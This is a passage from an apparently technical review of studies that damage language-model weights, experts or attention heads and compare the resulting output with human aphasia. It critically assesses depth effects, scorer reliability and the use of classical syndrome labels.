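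At s = 1, several of the seven lesions are equivalent. Zeroing gate, up or down makes the formula above equal zero. Zeroing the value or output matrix makes the output of attention zero. Zeroing the query or key matrix makes all attention scores equal, so each token attends equally to every token available to it. Complete zeroing therefore produces only three kinds of damage. In one of the paper's control experiments, fully zeroing gate or up in 13 layers of Gemma gave identical values on every measure. Roll and colleagues found that query and key lesions had similar effects, as did value and output lesions. They related this to the matrices' roles in attention; at s = 1, the similarity follows from the arithmetic, whatever the model has learned.

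The models have 90 layers in total, so the design gives 90 × 7 × 4 = 2,520 lesions, though the paper reports 2,528. Each damaged model answered 20 prompts, always choosing the most probable token and generating at most 80 tokens. The 112,426 scored outputs include repeated runs, and 44,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates.

### The Text Aphasia Battery

*The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapts a clinical test for models that only read and write text. In one part, the model answers open questions, such as what its first job was. In the others, it has to pick the animal with a mane from six words, answer yes-or-no questions such as whether babysitters watch babies, and repeat words and sentences exactly.

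In the 2026 study, the scoring model checked each output for 21 symptoms. The 2025 version of the battery had 19, excluding "halting and effortful" speech and "target unclear" as unsuitable for text. The 2026 study's depth figure groups 19 of the 21 symptoms as follows.

| Category | Symptoms |
|---|---|
| Semantic | unclear meaning, unclear target, wrong content words, neologisms ("blorf"), jargon, empty speech, word-finding trouble |
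| Syntactic | missing word endings, missing function words ("I going store"), short and simplified sentences, garbled grammar |
| Phonological | sound errors ("coffah" for "coffee"), repeated attempts at a word |
| Fluency | false starts ("a ca cat"), restarted phrases, halting speech |
| Other | repetition, stock phrases, going off topic |

The scorer was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a definition and an example of each symptom and two passages with the correct labels. The 2025 paper compared its labels with those of speech-language pathologists, using Cohen's kappa:

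κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. On 82 texts that two or three pathologists had rated, kappa, with common symptoms weighted more heavily, was 0.255 between Gemini and the majority of the experts and 0.286 among the experts. Gemini therefore agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but they often disagreed about which symptoms a text showed. Averaging thousands of labels reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as labeling any broken text unclear.

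A model with its layer 1 gate matrix zeroed wrote "The following, the, the, the" and continued in the same way. Gemini labelled this output as having stock phrases, short and simplified sentences, and unclear meaning. A model with 75% of its layer 15 gate weights zeroed gave "kneec" as the name of the object used for cutting. Gemini labelled this as a sound error, a neologism and repetition, so one invented word counted as an error of both form and meaning.

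### Symptoms at different depths

To compare depths, Roll and colleagues used the lesions of 75% or 100% severity and pooled the five models by relative depth. Four semantic symptoms (unclear meaning, unclear target, neologisms and wrong content words) were concentrated in the first half of the layers. Three grammatical symptoms (missing endings, missing function words, and short and simplified sentences) peaked at the very first layers. The phonological and fluency symptoms peaked near 60% depth. They report that lesions beyond about 70% depth had almost no effect on any symptom.

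The researchers speculate that the model might work out meaning and grammar in earlier layers and use later layers mainly to put the result into words. Later layers are closer to the output, where the model selects its next token, and this selection is the closest a text model comes to articulation.

The idea that late layers turn meaning into text fits the order of the peaks but not the 70% limit. If it were right, damage just before the output should affect word form most visibly. But damaging the last five or so layers of a 16-layer model appears to make no difference to form or anything else. The model would have to finish turning meaning into text by about two thirds of the way through its layers.

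Differences in severity could also explain the order of symptoms. The researchers found that early layers were more necessary on average, so early lesions more often cause a complete breakdown, as in the string of "the". That string has no grammar to examine, yet it counts as "short and simplified", one of the three symptoms behind the early peak for grammar. Milder damage in later layers may leave enough of a sentence intact for a false start or a misspelt word to be noticeable. The symptoms could then appear in the same order even if all the layers did similar work and differed only in how much harm damaging them caused.

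Comparing early and middle lesions that do equal total harm would test this. The researchers matched attention and feed-forward lesions in this way, but not lesions at different depths.

### What the depth figure hides

The depth results come from a colour map in which the researchers rescaled each symptom to its own range:

rescaled rate = (rate − lowest rate) / (highest rate − lowest rate)

The map gives a symptom that rises from 0.1% to 0.3% the same colours as one that rises from 5% to 40%, so it shows where each symptom peaks but not whether the peak is large enough to matter.

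The main text and appendices give averages over all depths, including figures for intact models on the open-ended prompts, but not raw rates by depth. The table combines these averages with the reported peaks. Each rate is the average for one symptom in the category.

| Category | Reported peak | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | first half | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Syntactic | first layers | 1.3% | 1.1% |
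| Phonological | near 60% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Fluency | near 60% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Other | not stated | 33.4% | 32.3% |

Semantic symptoms were slightly less common in the damaged models than in the intact ones. The averages include light lesions and lesions to late layers, so they could hide a strong effect of heavy early damage. The mix of models in the two columns may also differ. But intact models already go off topic or repeat themselves so often that a depth curve needs to show the increase over the intact rate, and the published curve doesn't show it.

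The claim about late layers has the same weakness. A colour near zero beyond 70% depth means that a symptom is close to its lowest rate across all depths. That rate could still be high for a symptom such as repetition, which Gemini detected in 43.4% of damaged outputs. Showing that late lesions do nothing requires a comparison with the undamaged model.

Phonological symptoms were rare. Their average rate over all prompts was 0.2%, or about 90 of the 44,527 distinct outputs for each symptom. If those were spread evenly over four severities and ten bands of depth, each band would have four or five outputs at the two mapped severities combined. The heavier lesions probably caused more than an even share, but a peak near 60% depth could still rest on a dozen outputs, each labelled by a scorer that often disagrees with experts.

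Pooling the models may also hide differences between them. Instruction tuning reduced the total number of symptoms by 81%. If that ratio held for all five models and each counted equally, the two base models would produce 78% of the symptoms (2 / (2 + 3 × 0.19)), and the depth map would mainly describe them. The paper doesn't report separate curves for each model family, which would show whether Gemma, with ten more layers, follows the same pattern. The introduction says that meaning and grammar symptoms "reliably" come from earlier layers, but the data better support an appendix that lists the depth maps among exploratory results that can only suggest hypotheses.

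### Non-words as errors of form

How neologisms are classified affects the depth pattern. The 2025 paper grouped them with sound errors and wrong content words as "lexical". The 2026 study classed neologisms as semantic and sound errors as phonological. However, an appendix to that study describes phonological symptoms in model output as "nonwords, malformed strings, or near-word substitutions", which fits neologisms such as "blorf" as well as sound errors such as "coffah".

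If neologisms count as errors of form, then errors of form no longer come only from damage to the later layers. Neologisms are concentrated in the first half of the stack, while sound errors and repeated attempts at a word peak about 60% of the way through. Grammatical errors still peak at the first layers. The semantic category keeps three of its four early symptoms, so errors of meaning still appear early, but there is no longer a clear sequence from meaning to form.

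Neologisms are also common enough to affect a combined curve. Their rate was 0.52 percentage points higher after feed-forward lesions than after attention lesions, so it was at least 0.52% after feed-forward lesions, more than twice the overall average for a phonological symptom. If the early concentration is real, a curve for all errors of form might well peak in the first half.

Counting neologisms as form errors would not make these results match those from picture naming, where non-words occurred mainly after noise was added to the last quarter of LLaVA's layers. Zeroing a late matrix removes an update that the model may not need, whereas noise can raise the scores of arbitrary word fragments. This difference could explain why late damage produced many non-words only in the picture-naming experiment.

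The paper does not name the model that produced "Kneec", so it is hard to tell how deep in the network the lesion was. Counting from 0, layer 15 is at 60% depth in Gemma, exactly where the phonological peak should be, but in the 16-layer models it is the last layer, where lesions supposedly have almost no effect.

### Symptoms that rise and fall together

Roll and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the colour map, correlating the two depth curves for each pair of symptoms. The average correlation was 0.521 for pairs within a category and 0.226 for pairs from different categories. When they shuffled the category labels 5,000 times, a difference this large appeared in about two shuffles (p = 0.0004). Rescaling can't have created this result, because stretching or shifting either curve doesn't change the correlation.

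The average was 0.971 for symptoms in the "other" category, 0.578 for semantic symptoms, 0.541 for syntactic symptoms and 0.295 for fluency symptoms, which is only slightly above the average for unrelated pairs. Weighted by the number of pairs, these figures average 0.60, but the stated average is 0.521. Without the "other" category, which covers repetition and drifting rather than form, grammar or meaning, the weighted average falls to 0.48.

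The categories in this test also differ from those in the depth figure. The figure shows seven semantic symptoms, which would form 21 pairs, but the test has only 15 semantic pairs, the number that six symptoms would form. The figure also shows two phonological symptoms, but the test includes no phonological pair, so it provides no direct evidence that phonological symptoms share a depth profile.

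Some of the correlation within categories may come from overlapping definitions. For example, Gemini labeled one garbled output with jargon, neologisms and unclear meaning, all semantic labels. If the same outputs tend to receive several semantic labels, the curves for those labels will rise and fall together whichever layers are damaged.

Even a perfect version of this test could not distinguish modules from a gradient. If every symptom exactly followed its category's curve in the earlier worked example, where the bell curves for meaning and form overlap, symptoms measured at eleven evenly spaced depths would correlate at 1.0 within a category and 0.43 between categories. That difference would be large and highly significant, although the curves contain no boundary. The researchers' result is evidence that depth affects some groups of symptoms differently. A module would also require a sharp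 change between neighbouring layers, which the researchers did not test for.

### Damage to attention and to the feed-forward part

Layers also have an internal division that cuts across depth. Roll and colleagues compared attention and feed-forward lesions in the same model and layer at the same severity. Feed-forward damage left at least one symptom in 59.4% of outputs and attention damage in 56.8%, so the overall harm was similar. To compare the mixtures, they computed a distance between the two sets of symptom rates:

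distance = √[Σ_k (f_k − a_k)²]

Here f_k and a_k are the rates of symptom k after feed-forward and attention damage. The distance was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.45 to 5.66. With complete zeroing, it rose to 8.05. Feed-forward damage led to more unclear meaning, stock phrases and drifting off topic. According to the researchers, attention damage disproportionately affected sound and fluency. But in the matched comparison, false starts, a fluency symptom, were about one point more common after feed-forward damage.

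The contrast between attention and feed-forward lesions is real on average but small, about as large as the typical change from one severity level to the next (3.68 points). A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of lesion apart was right 55% of the time on a model it had not seen, where guessing would give 50%. Separating attention from feed-forward matrices gave the largest distance of any split of the seven matrices into groups of three and four, but grouping query, key and value against the other four came close at 3.27 points. All five models shifted in the same general direction, but with so few models that agreement is not statistically significant (p = 0.091).

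The paper does not calculate the same distance between early and middle layers, so it is unclear whether depth or component affects the mixture of symptoms more. Depth probably affects total harm far more than component does. Feed-forward and attention damage differ by less than three percentage points in how often a symptom appears, whereas the effect of a lesion reportedly falls from its maximum near the input to almost nothing after 70% of the model's depth. Applying the distance formula to early and middle lesions with equal total symptoms would allow a fair comparison of the mixtures.

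The researchers also matched attention and feed-forward lesions by how much each changed the next-token probabilities and the final state of the residual stream. Across 96 matched pairs from Gemma and Llama, the median distance between symptom rates was 27.2 points. This is much larger than 3.73, but each lesion in these pairs covers only 20 prompts, so a single answer changes a symptom's rate by five points. Two symptoms that each differ on four answers are enough to produce a distance of 28. Without knowing the distance between two matched attention lesions, we can't tell how much of the 27.2 points comes from the difference in component.

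### Replacement values, masks and scorers

The study includes many controls, mostly for the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage. Several also affect how far the depth results can be trusted.

To check whether zero was a misleading choice, the researchers instead replaced Gemma's removed weights with the mean of the whole matrix. The results were broadly similar, but the means were so small (a combined size of 0.2% of the weights they replaced) that this was almost the same as using zero. When the researchers used the mean of each row or column, the contrast between key and feed-forward lesions resembled the original much less (cosine similarity about 0.4, against 0.81 for the overall mean). Resampling is meant to keep the next layer's input close to normal, but none of these replacements does.

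**Random masks.** The main experiment used a single random mask for each partial lesion. The researchers varied the mask in four Gemma layers and measured simple features of the text, such as length and variety of words. Changing only the mask altered the output almost as much as switching from the key matrix to a feed-forward matrix (average distances of 2.42 and 2.51). In a smaller check with symptom labels, switching the matrix had a somewhat larger effect than changing the mask (0.173 against 0.135). Pooling results across models and matrices reduces this noise in the depth map, but interpreting a bump at one layer would be risky. Complete zeroing uses no random mask, so a depth curve from those lesions alone would avoid the problem.

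**Decoding.** Always choosing the most probable token encourages repetition. When the researchers instead sampled from the likely tokens and penalised repetition, the symptom profiles of gate and up lesions still somewhat resembled the originals (cosine similarities of 0.68 and 0.67), but the profile of key lesions became almost unrelated to its original (0.07). This suggests that the symptoms of attention damage depend heavily on how tokens are chosen.

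Gemma 4 E2B, a smaller Google model used as a second scorer, rescored 300 outputs and agreed with Gemini on 93.6% of labels. Most symptoms are rare, so the scorers agreed mainly by marking them absent, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.455. On a balanced set of outputs, the two scorers' labels showed differences of similar size between key and feed-forward damage (9.9 and 9.2 points), but different symptoms made up those differences (the cosine similarity between the two patterns was −0.38). A third scorer, from the Qwen family, agreed with Gemini hardly better than chance, with a weighted kappa of 0.026.

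The disagreement also affects the main result. Unclear meaning alone accounts for more than half of the squared distance between attention and feed-forward damage, and Gemma's agreement with Gemini on that symptom was close to chance (κ = 0.069). Measures that need no scorer, such as word variety and how much of the prompt reappears in the answer, also differed between the two kinds of damage. There is therefore better evidence that the two kinds differ than for how the paper describes the difference. The paper reports no depth curve from a second scorer, so the order of the depth peaks depends on Gemini's labels.

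### Larger models

The effects of single-layer damage mostly disappeared in larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (about 7 billion parameters), zeroing a component in one layer produced no detectable symptoms, and damaging pairs of components had minimal effects. The contrast between gate and key weights returned only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. Zeroing 25% of the gate weights then caused repetition in 41% of outputs, compared with 2% for the key weights. These tests were small, with only 12 conditions, and they don't show how the effects vary with layer depth.

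Researchers zeroed 75% of the gate weights in layer 7, 18 or 28 of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 70 items on grammar and meaning. Damaging layer 7 lowered accuracy by 52.5 percentage points on grammar and 30.0 on meaning. Averaged over the three layers, the losses were 17.5 and 10.0 points, exactly a third as large, so the lesions in layers 18 and 28 combined had no net effect. This supports the claim that early layers are more fragile, but damaging layer 7 impaired both grammar and meaning.

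The 7B result contrasts with the damage to LLaVA, a larger model in which strong noise in a single layer could almost eliminate correct naming. The models and tasks differ, but the gap suggests that removing part of a layer's contribution harms a large model less than putting wrong values into the residual stream. Even when zeroing a component causes no symptoms, that component may still play a role in form, grammar or meaning, because other layers may compensate for its loss.

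## Damaging components chosen for their function

Damaging a whole layer may disrupt several mechanisms at once. If a model had separate parts for grammar and meaning, each spread over many layers, the experiments described so far could miss both. Some researchers therefore first look for the components, in any layer, that matter most for one ability, and then damage only those.

Most of these studies target two classical types of aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak slowly and with effort and leave out function words and word endings, but they still understand fairly well. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but their speech carries little meaning and they understand poorly. If a model contained a module for grammar, damaging that module should produce Broca-like output and leave meaning largely intact. It should also impair grammar more than damaging the same number of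 randomly chosen components, including on sentences that weren't used to identify the module.

### Experts and a router

Mixture-of-experts models are a natural place to look for modules because their designers have already divided them into parts. In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, the feed-forward part of each layer processes every token as a whole. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer instead has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. The router scores every expert for the current token, and only those with the highest scores run:

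feed-forward output = Σ g_i · E_i(x), summed over the chosen experts

Here x is the token's vector, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is the weight the router gives that expert. OLMoE, an openly available model, has 16 layers with 64 experts each, 1,024 in all. In every layer, the router picks 8 experts for each token.

Any division of labour among experts develops during training, without anyone assigning them to grammar or meaning, and it may not follow linguistic lines. An expert that happens to receive mostly words such as "the" and "of" could look like a grammar expert simply because of those words.

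### Damaging one expert at a time

In *Bridging Brains and Models*, Yifan Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) damaged each of OLMoE's experts in turn by overwriting its weights with random numbers of a normal size. They preferred this to zeroing the weights because injured brain tissue often remains active. The router still sends tokens to the damaged expert, which adds wrong numbers to the residual stream.

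After each lesion, the researchers tested the model on meaning and on grammar. For meaning, they correlated the model's similarity ratings for 17,824 sentence pairs with human ratings. For grammar, they used part of BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. The model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher average log probability. The intact model reached a correlation of 0.569 on meaning and 75.4% accuracy on grammar, where guessing would give 50%.

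Damaging any of 551 experts lowered the meaning score, and damaging any of 1,020 lowered the grammar score, so neither score appears to depend on a small specialised group. Noise alone would make about half of the experts, or 512, seem to lower the meaning score, so many of the 551 may have no real effect on it. Almost every expert appears to contribute to grammar, unless the grammar test is sensitive to wrong numbers from any source.

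Most individual effects were small. Expert 57 in the first layer had the largest effect on both tests, lowering the correlation by 0.122 and the accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. The next largest effect on meaning was 0.033. The 15 most important experts for each ability had four in common, whereas two random sets of 15 would share 0.2 on average. The router may use these four "hubs" more often than other experts, in which case damaging them would hurt performance on any task.

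The researchers spared the four hubs and damaged the remaining experts in batches, starting with the most important. Damaging the top 10% of the 551 meaning experts lowered the correlation to 0.107. Damaging the top 10% of the 1,020 grammar experts lowered accuracy to 57.4%, and with more than 30% damaged it settled near 49%, no better than guessing. When asked how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, the model with damaged meaning experts wrote about "the process of a process", and the one with damaged grammar experts wrote "classic" five times in a row. Wang and colleagues compare these answers to Wernicke's and Broca's aphasia.

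The researchers do not report how damage to the meaning experts affected grammar, or how damage to the grammar experts affected meaning. Without those scores, the study can't show even a single dissociation, because each lesion may have ruined both abilities. They also chose and tested the experts on the same benchmarks and did not compare the results with random damage. Reusing the test sentences exaggerates the effect of the chosen experts, but is unlikely to explain a fall from 0.57 to 0.11. Damaging the same number of experts at random, about 55, might have caused much of that fall.

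The paper also contradicts itself on how widely each ability is spread. In the introduction, it links Broca-like deficits to widespread damage and Wernicke-like deficits to more local damage, but in the results section, it describes grammar as depending on a smaller set of experts. The lesions behind the sandwich answers were nearly the same size, at about 110 meaning experts (20% of 551) and 102 grammar experts (10% of 1,020).

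Wang and colleagues froze the damaged experts and trained the rest of the model on everyday dialogues. Grammar accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.4%, and the meaning correlation from 0.089 to 0.210. Training on 70% of the benchmark items raised grammar accuracy on the other 30% to 98.9% and the meaning correlation to 0.619, both above the intact model's scores. The undamaged experts could evidently learn both tasks, but scores this high reflect practice on the test more than recovery of a lost function.

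### Experts linked to patients' speech

A follow-up from largely the same group, *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), addressed several of these problems. It compared OLMoE with OLMo, a dense model with the same number of layers. OLMo has no experts, so the researchers divided its feed-forward parts into small groups of units and treated each group as a component.

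To find components linked to each type of aphasia, the researchers trained copies of the models further on transcripts from AphasiaBank, a large database of speech by people with and without aphasia. One copy of each model learned from 313 samples of Broca's aphasia and another from 63 samples of Wernicke's. During this training, they computed the importance of every weight:

importance = Σ_s |g_s × θ_s|

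Here θ_s is the weight's value at training step s, and g_s is its gradient, which measures how steeply the model's error changes with that weight. A component's score is the sum of the importance of all its weights. The researchers then damaged the highest-scoring 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of components. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 experts.

They tested the damaged models on a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical examination of spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming. Its total score, the Aphasia Quotient, runs from 0 to 100, and a score below 93.8 counts as aphasia. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Both targeted and random damage lowered the quotient, and larger lesions lowered it further. Targeted damage always lowered it more than random damage of the same size. The gap was widest for the largest lesions, where the randomly damaged models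 still scored fairly high. The paper plots the quotients after damage but does not state their values.

A drop below 93.8 means little here, because the intact models were at most one point above it. The scale may also differ from the clinical one. The paper computes the quotient as

AQ = 2 × (speech + comprehension/12 + repetition/10 + naming/4)

With 20 points for speech and 100 for repetition, this formula has a maximum of 100 only if comprehension is worth 120 points and naming 40. The standard battery gives comprehension 200 points and divides them by 20, and gives naming 100 points and divides them by 10. The comparison between targeted and random damage doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it is the more useful result.

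This comparison is stronger evidence than the 2025 lesions, because the researchers used patients' transcripts to choose the components and separate clinical questions to test them. It shows that the chosen components matter more than average ones. It is less clear whether they matter for a particular kind of language, because the importance score favours components with large weights and large gradients, and many of the same components might score highly if the model learned from any other text. Components chosen in the same way using healthy people's transcripts would be a better control than randomly chosen ones.

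The Aphasia Quotient also combines four abilities into one number, so a low score could reflect either a grammatical deficit or a loss of meaning. In OLMo, the scores after Broca-targeted and Wernicke-targeted damage became similar as the lesions grew. In OLMoE, Wernicke-targeted damage lowered the quotient faster than Broca-targeted damage did. Wang and colleagues take this difference as a sign that experts are more specialised than the components of a dense model, but it could instead mean that one set of experts is more important overall. Separate scores for comprehension, repetition and naming would be more informative.

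Evidence about the kind of deficit comes mainly from answers to one question, "How are you today?" OLMoE answered only "Yes" after Broca-targeted damage, and OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." after Wernicke-targeted damage. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish the two types of aphasia and applied it to outputs from the copies that had learned from patients' transcripts. It assigned 80–95% of these outputs to the intended type, which shows that the models could imitate patients but provides no evidence about the effects of damage.

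The group also checked which grammatical phenomena in BLiMP depended on the chosen components. In OLMoE, the experts were important for particular phenomena, such as which subjects and objects a verb requires, while in OLMo the importance was more diffuse. This supports some specialisation among experts. But the experts linked to each type of aphasia mattered for much the same phenomena, and those linked to Broca's mattered only somewhat more for verbs and their arguments, so the result is weak evidence for a division between grammar and meaning.

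### A Chinese model that describes a picture

In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Chengcheng Wang and Li (2025) studied VisualCLA, a 32-layer model that describes images in Chinese. They had it describe the "Cookie Theft" drawing, a standard picture in aphasia examinations, and compared its text with descriptions by 51 Mandarin-speaking patients. Of these, 16 had Broca's aphasia, 11 had Wernicke's and 24 had global aphasia, which severely impairs all language abilities.

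The researchers used two measures of similarity between the model's text and the patient's. BLEU-1 is based on the share of words in the model's text that also occur in the patient's. BERTScore compares words by their vectors in a language model, so different words with similar meanings also count. They damaged one layer at a time and averaged the scores over all layers.

| Compared with speech in | BLEU-1 | BERTScore |
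|---|---|---|
| Wernicke's aphasia | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.03 |
| Broca's aphasia | 0.06 ± 0.03 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Global aphasia | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.57 ± 0.01 |

The damaged models' text was most similar to the speech of people with Wernicke's aphasia, and the researchers found the same when they damaged single attention heads. The differences are small and may not result from the damage. A large model that loses one head usually stays fluent, and fluent text will share more words with the fluent speech typical of Wernicke's. The paper gives no scores for the intact model, whose text might also have been closest to Wernicke's.

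*Functional specificity in multimodal large language models and the human brain* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier poster from the same group, found the opposite for attention heads in the same model. Models with more disabled heads resembled only motor aphasia, which roughly corresponds to Broca's, while models with more disabled layers resembled several types. The poster covered 88 patients and also used a trained classifier, but the number of disabled heads is the most likely reason for the conflict. Disabling one head may leave the text fluent, while disabling many may reduce it to fragments that look like Broca's aphasia, in which case the apparent syndrome depends on the severity of the damage.

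Wang and Li then damaged individual weights. To choose them, they trained VisualCLA further on descriptions by healthy speakers and used the gradients to find the most important 1% of weights in each of its 224 submodules (seven per layer). Damaging these weights in 16 submodules led to Broca-like text, in 5 to Wernicke-like text and in 3 to text like that of global aphasia. They concluded that Broca's aphasia is the hardest to reproduce because it requires the most damage. This follows only if all 16 submodules had to be damaged together. The description of the experiment also allows the reading that damage to any one of them was enough, which would make Broca's aphasia the easiest to reproduce.

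The model's version of global aphasia included random symbols such as "t-000}", which no patient would say. A longer preprint from the group, *Emergent modularity in large language models*, extends the comparison to two more types of aphasia. It reports that conduction aphasia, in which people have trouble repeating what they hear, was relatively easy to simulate, while anomic aphasia, which mainly affects word finding, was harder.

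This study used similarity to patients' speech both to assign submodules to syndromes and as evidence that the damage had reproduced those syndromes, so it had no separate test. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) provides such a test by applying the method to six English-language models, which retold Cinderella and explained how to make a sandwich. By the method's own criterion, the damage produced the intended syndrome in 15 of 48 cases. A new classifier, trained on AphasiaBank transcripts and examples of machine failure, labelled 47 of the answers: 35 as machine failures, 8 as healthy speech, 4 as conduction or anomic aphasia, and none as Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia.

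The original criterion also classified an undamaged model's Cinderella story as Broca's aphasia, so similarity to patients' words is a poor test of whether damage has caused a syndrome. This result doesn't directly refute the Chinese study, which used a different model and language, but it leaves little reason to treat that study's 16, 5 and 3 submodules as modules.

### Modules that are scattered across layers

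The 2025 study of OLMoE gives the clearest information on depth. It lists the layers of the 15 most important experts for each ability, and the table counts these experts in each quarter of the model's layers.

| Layers | Relative depth | Meaning only | Grammar only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0–20% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4–7 | 27–47% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 8–11 | 53–73% | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 12–15 | 80–100% | 0 | 5 | 2 |

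Experts for both abilities are spread over most of the model's layers, but most of the meaning experts are somewhat past the middle, and almost half of the grammar experts are in the last two layers. The meaning experts are at roughly the same depth as layers 17–29 of LLaVA, where noise most often caused semantic errors. The concentration of grammar experts near the output fits poorly with Roll and colleagues' finding that damage beyond 70% depth had almost no effect. However, these counts are small, and 10 of the 15 meaning experts each lowered the correlation by less than 0.01.

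The 2026 study of OLMoE and OLMo does not report which layers its chosen components are in. Wang and Li map their submodules by layer but draw no conclusion about depth.

A model could be modular by component without being modular by layer. Suppose that each of OLMoE's 16 layers had four experts that worked only on grammar and four that worked only on meaning. Damaging all 64 grammar experts would impair grammar and spare meaning. Damaging any whole layer would remove four experts of each kind, so the mixture of errors would be the same at every depth. An experimenter who damaged only whole layers would therefore miss both modules.

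The same model could also show a gradient across layers, even though each expert has only one function. If the first layer had six grammar experts and two meaning experts, the last had two grammar experts and six meaning experts, and the numbers changed gradually in between, then damaging later layers would cause gradually fewer grammatical errors and more errors of meaning. A gradient across layers therefore doesn't rule out modules made of smaller components.

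We don't know whether OLMoE works this way. A direct test would damage the grammar-only and meaning-only experts separately, match the overall harm, and measure both abilities on new sentences. If damaging the grammar-only experts mainly impaired grammar, and damaging the meaning-only experts mainly impaired meaning, that would be good evidence for scattered modules. If both lesions impaired both abilities about equally, the two lists of experts would probably reflect quirks of the tests used to identify them.

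### Resemblance to a syndrome

Roll and colleagues object to matching damaged models to named syndromes. They argue that a type such as Broca's aphasia covers patients with quite different problems, so a match with the label can hide large differences in individual symptoms. To show this, they scored 6,000 AphasiaBank responses, 1,000 of them from healthy speakers, for the same symptoms they scored in their damaged models' outputs.

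| Symptom | People | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Word-finding trouble | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Going off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently in the models than in people. In a smaller set of texts that speech-language pathologists had labelled, 50 of 306 human samples matched the pattern of a classical syndrome, compared with none of 255 model samples. In the human samples, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together (a correlation above 0.2), compared with three pairs in the model samples.

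These results show that damage to language models does not usually produce a human syndrome, but they are less decisive against the studies that choose components first. The rates in the table average over lesions at every depth and severity, including many that had little effect, while the other groups looked for the most damaging components. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that when they selected lesions for their resemblance to certain patient groups, they found some that matched. Their objection is strongest against claims that rest on a few sample answers or one similarity score. For example, a model that repeats "classic" five times shares a symptom with some patients, but repetition is also the most common behavior of damaged models.

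*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* searches for damage that experts would accept as aphasic. The researchers silenced each attention head alone and ranked the heads by how much this raised the classifier's probability of a chosen type of aphasia. They then silenced heads together in that order until the probability passed 50%, and restored any that weren't needed. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases across 11 models. With 101 heads silenced, for example, a Llama 2 model began its Cinderella story with "to tell a tale of Ct..". In a comparison of several search methods, human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels.

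Damage to selected heads can therefore produce answers that pass as aphasic. But the heads selected for Broca-like and Wernicke-like speech overlap, so they do not look like separate modules. When both lesions were made in the same model for the same task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. Across all 13 such pairs, the lesions shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. When silencing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

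The damaged models also produced the intended syndrome in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts, although the damage still caused general language problems. They correctly answered a median of 4 out of 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. The search had chosen each set of heads based on a single answer. With hundreds or thousands of combinations to try, it could find a set that made that answer look like Broca's aphasia without locating anything responsible for grammar.

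The positions of the heads are weak evidence about depth. In the larger Llama 2 model, 1,305 of the 1,600 heads could each be silenced without changing the Cinderella story, so they tied in the ranking. The program added tied heads from the first layer upwards, which favoured early layers regardless of their function.

The researchers had more success when they left the model intact and changed its residual stream. They measured how the stream differed on average between reading patients' transcripts and reading healthy speakers', and added this difference while the model was writing. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 when they damaged heads in the same models. The models evidently represent some of what distinguishes Broca's from Wernicke's aphasia, although the vectors for the two types pointed in nearly the same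 direction (median cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.90). But an intact model that writes like a patient has not lost the ability to use grammar or meaning, so this result can't show which components either ability depends on.

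## Grammar errors after damage at different depths

Grammar after damage is hard to measure in free text. Roll and colleagues relied on another language model to spot missing endings and function words, and when a damaged OLMoE writes "classic" five times, there is no grammar to judge. Minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, avoid both problems.

### A choice between two sentences

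BLiMP, which Wang and colleagues used on OLMoE's experts, contains 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs. A pair on subject-verb agreement might be "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model writes nothing. It passes if the grammatical sentence gets the higher total log probability:

log P(sentence) = Σ_t log p(token t | earlier tokens)

Both sentences begin with "The dogs", so the comparison depends only on whether the model gives "run" a higher probability than "runs" after those words.

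A forced choice like this can miss a lot of damage. Suppose an intact model gives "run" a probability of 2% and "runs" 0.1%, and damage cuts both by 99%. The model can barely continue the sentence, but it still passes because "run" remains more likely than "runs". Another lesion might leave the model's predictions almost intact but shift just enough probability from "run" to "runs" to make it fail.

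BLiMP covers agreement, ellipsis (leaving out words that the context supplies), polarity items (words such as "ever" that need a negative or similar context) and about ten other categories. *The Grammar of Transformers* still describes BLiMP's coverage of syntax as limited, and notes that several models match or outperform people on ellipsis, perhaps because its ellipsis violations are easy to detect. A second collection, Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), has about 350,000 pairs but tests only subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "themselves" and polarity items.

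### Silencing the negative side of a few neurons

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, used both collections to test a very small lesion. It affects the gate matrix in the feed-forward part. Each row of that matrix belongs to one neuron, and multiplying the row by a token's vector gives a single number a, the neuron's pre-activation. The layer then applies a fixed function to a. Older models often used one that turns every negative number into zero. Llama uses a smooth one:

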